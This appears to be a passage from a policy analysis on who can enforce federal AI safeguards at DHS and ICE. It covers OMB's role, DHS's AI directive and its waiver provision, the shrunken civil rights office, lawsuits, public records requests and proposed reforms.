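The FBI's tools are a closer comparison because they can also lead to an arrest. People the FBI arrests normally go before a criminal court and get a publicly funded lawyer if they can't afford one. People facing deportation have no general right to a government-paid lawyer, and many would have to challenge a wrong match or address on their own. The same vague inventory entry can therefore do more damage at ICE, where the person affected has fewer other ways to find out what the tool did.

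## Who can make DHS comply?

A person ICE misidentifies probably can't sue over a breach of OMB's AI rules, so enforcement depends mainly on other parts of the government. OMB and DHS's own leaders could stop ICE from using a tool that lacks the required safeguards, but there is no public record of either giving such an order. The inspector general and GAO can investigate and recommend changes, and Congress could write the safeguards into law.

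| Who | Access to DHS's internal records | Power to order a fix |
|---|---|---|
| OMB | Yes, on request | Yes |
| DHS's chief AI officer | Yes | In part; the officer can reclassify a tool as high-impact |
| DHS's privacy and civil rights offices | Yes | No; they advise and recommend |
| Inspector general | Yes | No |
| GAO | Yes | No |
| Congress | Yes, if a committee votes for a subpoena | Yes, by passing a law or restricting funds |
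| Courts | Records that bear on a lawsuit | Yes, if the plaintiff has a right to sue |

Sharma (2026) argues in *The Immigration Enforcement Hydra Without a Kill Switch* that automated immigration enforcement sidesteps institutional accountability. M-25-21 does require an agency to stop using a high-impact tool that lacks a mandatory safeguard. But unless OMB checks, the agency itself decides whether the safeguards are in place.

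### OMB

OMB can ask DHS at any time to prove that it has put the minimum practices in place, and it can examine the proof in "periodic accountability reviews". It can also request the written finding behind each of the 49 use cases that DHS exempted in the January 2026 inventory. DHS would find such a request hard to ignore, because OMB also prepares the president's budget.

No result of an accountability review at DHS appears to be public. OMB goes over agencies' inventory submissions with them, but this check can't catch an error like the one ICE made when it listed its translation tool as pre-deployment, because nothing in the entry looked wrong.

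OMB also has competing goals. In M-25-21, it told agencies to adopt AI faster and to "lessen the burden of bureaucratic restrictions". An order to stop using a particular tool would have to come from the same office that is pressing DHS to use more AI.

The next inventory is OMB's best opportunity to close some of the gaps. Without a new law, OMB could ask agencies when they finished each safeguard and the reason for each exemption. If OMB keeps last year's timetable, agencies will submit their entries in late December 2026 and publish them in late January 2027. As of early December, OMB does not appear to have published instructions. Agencies may already have them, since the internal version of the previous instructions that FedScoop obtained was dated June 2025.

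### DHS's chief AI officer

DHS's chief AI officer oversees compliance from inside the department. The officer keeps a central record of which tools are high-impact and can overrule a component that has exempted a tool. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs an AI governance board, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair. OMB requires the board to include people responsible for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, so one of them could object to Mobile Fortify in front of some of the department's most senior officials.

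But the chief AI officer also has to promote the use of AI. OMB wants officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept the risks of each tool, so the person who accepts them could be a manager who depends on the tool. Such a manager probably knows better than anyone in headquarters how officers use it, but also has the most to lose if DHS withdraws it.

### Directive 139-08 and its waiver

DHS has its own AI policy, Directive 139-08, in addition to OMB's rules. The department issued the first version in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. According to CDO Magazine, the uses it prohibited included improper profiling, retaliation against people for exercising their constitutional rights, and "unlawful or improper large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals".

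Revision 01 took effect in September 2026, and DHS released it the following month without an announcement. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, found it mostly consistent with the earlier version. DHS barely changed its ban on improper large-scale monitoring and improper predictions of people's emotional state or future behavior.

The word "improper" leaves DHS room for interpretation. ICE kept using the Hurricane Score, which predicted whether people would abscond, for more than a year after DHS issued the first directive, so DHS evidently did not consider every prediction of future behavior improper. It could also decide that the service it has bought from Thomson Reuters to monitor one million people is not improper.

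The main change lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the prohibitions. The only condition Wilkinson reports is that a waiver be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy". Under M-25-21, the officer can waive only the minimum practices, for one specific tool and on one of two grounds. The officer must also recertify the waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary.

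Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Wilkinson that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule", pointing out that the chief AI officer can lift a prohibition indefinitely without telling lawmakers or the public and without review by the privacy or civil rights offices. Rachel Levinson-Waldman, who co-wrote the October charge against DHS, called the provision "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through". She expects that any competent chief AI officer could write a justification explaining away a conflict with other policies.

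The condition limits the waiver. M-25-21 is government-wide policy, so the officer can't use the directive to excuse ICE from testing Mobile Fortify or training its officers. Those exemptions would still require a waiver under OMB's stricter rules. The officer also can't permit illegal surveillance.

This leaves uses that are legal but that DHS considers improper. Suppose ICE wanted to use AI to track the movements of everyone who attended certain public meetings, and its lawyers concluded that no law forbade it. The DHS directive would be the main obstacle, and one official could set it aside. M-25-21 has no list of prohibited uses. OMB would still require the minimum practices if the tool was high-impact. But DHS would have to publish only waivers of those practices, not of its own directive, so the public might never learn that it had lifted the ban.

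DHS could reasonably want some flexibility. After a terrorist attack, for example, it might need to track many phones at once and not have time to rewrite a directive. But a waiver that expired after 30 days and was sent to the relevant committees of Congress would also provide that flexibility.

### How ICE and DHS defend their oversight

When Wilkinson asked about the Thomson Reuters contract, an ICE spokesperson said that the agency's use of AI is "subject to applicable governance, use-case documentation, and reporting requirements". The spokesperson added that if Thomson Reuters uses AI for the contract, ICE's information office "will assess" whether that use is consistent with the directive.

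ICE can be held to this commitment when DHS publishes the next inventory. The commitment also shows that ICE awarded a $125 million contract without being able to say whether the service would use AI. That doesn't break OMB's rules, which require an impact assessment before an agency deploys a high-impact tool, not before it signs a contract. But it is harder for an agency to turn down a service it has already paid for.

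The directive's other changes are mixed. One narrows the chief privacy officer's duty. The officer previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, but now must ensure only that it "complies" with them. An app could comply with every privacy rule and still leave people with less privacy than before.

DHS also committed to sharing its custom-developed AI code and releasing it as open-source software. Bowman said this "could be a real transparency gain if DHS follows through". The code releases will probably reveal little about the most disputed tools, because Mobile Fortify relies on NEC's face recognition and ELITE is a Palantir product. M-25-21, which DHS was following, covers custom-developed code and makes exceptions for contracts and for risks to an agency's operations. Bowman also warned that a component could take a model that DHS had reviewed for one mission and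 use it for another, where the effects on privacy and civil rights might be entirely different.

### The privacy and civil rights offices

The privacy office reviews systems that handle personal information, and the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties investigates complaints and advises the department. Neither can force ICE to drop a tool. For example, ICE deployed Mobile Fortify without publishing the new privacy assessment that privacy officers had said the app needed.

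The civil rights office is now much smaller. On March 21, 2025, DHS told nearly all the staff of that office and of two immigration ombudsmen that it was abolishing their jobs, according to WOLA, a human rights group. The week before, senior Democrats on two Senate committees had warned DHS that the civil rights office's role was "statutorily-required", New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported.

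Advocacy groups sued, arguing that DHS could not eliminate three offices that Congress had ordered it to maintain. Government Executive's *DHS says it won't eliminate oversight offices but is still pursuing layoffs* (2025) reports that DHS gave up its plan to close the offices but not the layoffs. One of the plaintiffs, Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights (2025), says the civil rights office shrank from about 150 people to about 22. A DHS official's court declaration, summarized by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, matches the lower figure, listing a head, 20 full-time employees and one person to write reports. On May 23, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes refused to pause the cuts.

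That is a reduction of about 85%. The office had fewer people in 2025 than DHS had high-impact AI tools in January 2026 (55), and AI is only a small part of the office's work. Even before the layoffs, the inspector general had found that the office lacked the resources to oversee AI properly.

ProPublica reported that the office's staff also had to stop opening investigations based on media reports and could consider only official complaints from the public. If that rule still applies, it seriously weakens oversight of AI, because the public learned about Mobile Fortify from journalists, and a person it misidentifies may not know they have anything to complain about.

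DHS says it remains committed to civil rights. Its spokesperson, Tricia McLaughlin, said the three offices had "obstructed immigration enforcement by adding bureaucratic hurdles" and had often acted as internal adversaries, according to FedAgent's *DHS Cuts Three Civil Rights Offices for “Obstructing” Immigration Enforcement*. Some of their reviews may have been slow or duplicated other work. But an oversight office that does its job will sometimes cause delays, and DHS has not shown who now does the dismissed staff's work.

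### The inspector general and GAO

The inspector general can compare DHS's internal records with what the department publishes. Auditors found 66 AI uses this way that DHS had left out of its reporting. They warned that without proper governance, DHS's use of AI was more likely to "infringe upon the safety and rights of the American people", as Biometric Update reported. DHS agreed with the findings, but nobody can force it to act on the auditors' 20 recommendations.

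DHS's inspector general could also check whether the department has classified its tools correctly. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Small Business Administration's inspector general told that agency in September to improve how it classifies high-impact uses and to set up an AI governance board. In a similar audit, DHS's inspector general could read the written finding for ELITE and ask officers how they use the map. That would do more to settle the dispute over exemptions than further reading of the inventory.

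GAO's recommendations aren't binding either. In its 2023 review of AI inventories, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including OMB. DHS's record suggests they work slowly. GAO recommended in December 2023 that DHS complete its inventory, and found in February 2026, more than two years later, that the inventory included the required information. GAO reports to Congress, so an agency has more reason to act quickly when members of Congress take up GAO's findings.

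### Congress

A congressional committee can summon DHS officials and demand test results, but usually only if the majority party agrees. Democrats, who have led the criticism of ICE's technology, have mostly had to use weaker tools. On July 15, 2026, Representatives Delia Ramirez and Hank Johnson held a "shadow hearing" on the subject, according to Human Rights Watch's *Technology Expands ICE's Capacity for Abuse* (2026). The organizers of an unofficial hearing can collect testimony from willing witnesses, but they can't compel anyone from ICE to attend.

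Congress's strongest power is its control over spending. Congress could bar DHS from spending money on any high-impact tool that lacks a completed impact assessment. Instead, Hendrix notes, the Republican-controlled Congress passed a budget bill in 2025 that included billions of dollars for expanding surveillance.

States also have a little leverage because they can limit the data they share with federal agencies, which could leave tools like ELITE with fewer addresses. But according to Mackler, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that discourages states from regulating AI by threatening them with lawsuits and the loss of federal money.

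### Can a private person sue?

Private citizens probably can't sue to make DHS comply with M-25-21 itself. The memorandum is an instruction from one part of the executive branch to the others, and OMB did not give private citizens a right to enforce it. Trump's 2020 executive order on inventories expressly rules out private suits to enforce the order.

Section 7225, the inventory law, is a somewhat better basis for a lawsuit. It gives no specific right to sue, so a plaintiff would have to use the Administrative Procedure Act. Under that act, a person harmed by a federal agency can ask a court to overturn an unlawful decision or to order an action the agency has unlawfully failed to take. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can order only a specific action that the law requires.

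Publishing a list once a year is specific enough, but DHS could argue that the law doesn't require DHS to do it. Congress addressed Section 7225 to the director of OMB, who has already given agencies the instruction. Congress also asked for publication only "to the extent practicable".

A plaintiff must also have suffered a concrete injury, which can include being denied information. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue for information that they said election law entitled them to see. But in 2017, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the privacy group EPIC, which had tried to make a presidential commission complete a privacy assessment before collecting voter data. The judges reasoned that the requirement existed to protect individuals' privacy, and that EPIC was not a voter whose data was at stake. A suit over a missing inventory would be stronger on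 this point because Congress wanted the inventories to be public.

A court might therefore order DHS to publish an inventory if it released none. A lawsuit over a vague answer or a late update would be much less likely to succeed, because the rules on those come only from OMB.

People can still sue over what ICE does with a tool, as Illinois and Chicago have done over Mobile Fortify. Someone ICE detained because of a false match could argue that the detention was unconstitutional. Proof that ICE had skipped the required tests might help show that officers had little reason to trust the match, even if breaking OMB's rules was not itself grounds for the suit.

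Winning in court may not be enough to make DHS comply, however. Hendrix reports that in January 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota listed 96 court orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases. The judge was ruling on a person's detention, not on AI, but the list suggests that ICE might not promptly obey an order about an app either.

### What public records suits can achieve

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records and gives them a clear right to sue if the agency refuses or doesn't answer. These suits have revealed more about DHS's AI than any enforcement of OMB's rules has. For example, they showed that ICE's internal and public lists of tools differed in 2024.

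Mackler reports that US Citizenship and Immigration Services expanded Asylum Text Analytics nationwide before DHS had approved the tool's privacy assessment. The tool flags asylum applications, but officers needed special authorization to raise its findings in an interview. An applicant could therefore face extra scrutiny without a chance to explain, for example, why their application used the same wording as someone else's.

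Documents can reveal problems that don't fit in an inventory entry. Mackler describes a feedback loop in the Hurricane Score, which took into account how closely ICE was already supervising a person. Closer supervision could raise the score, which could then justify even closer supervision. ICE's January entry for the tool had an answer to every safeguard question, but none of them would have alerted a reader to the feedback loop.

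But a records suit can only produce documents that exist. It can't make ICE test an app, and the agency can withhold some law enforcement records. The suits are also slow. Just Futures Law and its partners filed theirs in October 2024, and people were still finding new information in the records in August 2026.

AI may leave fewer records than older ways of working. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether the output counts as a record depends partly on whether the agency relies on it for a decision. If an officer detains someone because of a face match, the match should usually qualify. But agencies may destroy "transitory" records once they no longer need them, so a match that an officer ignored could be deleted before anyone requested it.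 Ignored matches would help show how often the app is wrong.

### Proposals for stronger rules

Some proposals would need no new law. Bowman told FedScoop that "the file gets thinner" when DHS decides a tool is less risky than it first thought, and he wants a written justification for every downgrade. OMB already requires one, on the better reading of M-25-21, and could remove the doubt by adding a field for the reason to the inventory form.

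OMB could also require agencies to publish a summary of their test results. Agencies already have to test high-impact tools before deploying them, so most of the extra work would be deciding what to release. For Mobile Fortify, even three figures would help: the number of people in the test, the share the app failed to recognize, and the share it matched to someone else.

Mackler proposes suspending any system that lacks a completed, public privacy assessment, and argues that the government could do this under the E-Government Act of 2002. The rule would have to specify what counts as an assessment, because ICE says a 2019 assessment of a different database covers Mobile Fortify and could claim that it already complies.

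She also wants people to be told when AI contributes to a decision about them and to have a chance to challenge it, and she wants documented standards for human review. Third, she proposes independent audits, because DHS currently decides for itself which tools are too sensitive to disclose. WOLA wants DHS to reverse the 2025 layoffs and Congress to give the oversight offices new powers and money.

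Congress has considered similar rules, with support from both parties. In 2024, Republican James Comer, Democrat Jamie Raskin and several colleagues introduced the Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act in the House. It would have required agencies to publish a "governance charter" for each high-risk AI system and created a process for notifying people substantially affected by AI-influenced decisions. In the Senate, Democrat Gary Peters and Republican Thom Tillis introduced the PREPARED for AI Act, which would have made agencies classify AI systems by risk. Committees approved both bills, but neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends in January 2027 will also lapse.

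A new law could set fixed deadlines and prevent the next OMB memorandum from changing the safeguards. But a deadline does little unless missing it has consequences. M-25-21 already had a deadline and a penalty, and DHS still hasn't shown publicly that it complied. Congress could require the inspector general to certify compliance each year, or cut off money for tools that don't comply.

### The case against

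DHS's strongest objection is that its operations require secrecy. For example, telling people that an algorithm flagged their application could help fraudsters learn which wording to avoid. That is a good reason to withhold some details, but a weaker reason to reject an independent audit, because an auditor can read sensitive files without publishing them.

The second objection is that each new document takes staff time to write and clear for release. The White House blames bureaucracy for agencies' slow adoption of AI, and OMB reduced the number of categories in the inventory in 2025, as FedScoop reported. But DHS had only 55 high-impact entries in January, so the burden would be modest if the new duties applied only to those tools. The Federation of American Scientists argues that inventories also help agencies track which AI projects succeed and help vendors learn what agencies need.

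Adding requirements for high-impact AI tools gives an agency more reason to decide that a tool isn't high-impact. If Congress required published test results for high-impact tools and changed nothing else, DHS could respond by exempting more of them. Lawmakers would first need to require a public reason for each exemption and let someone outside the component that uses the tool overturn the exemption.
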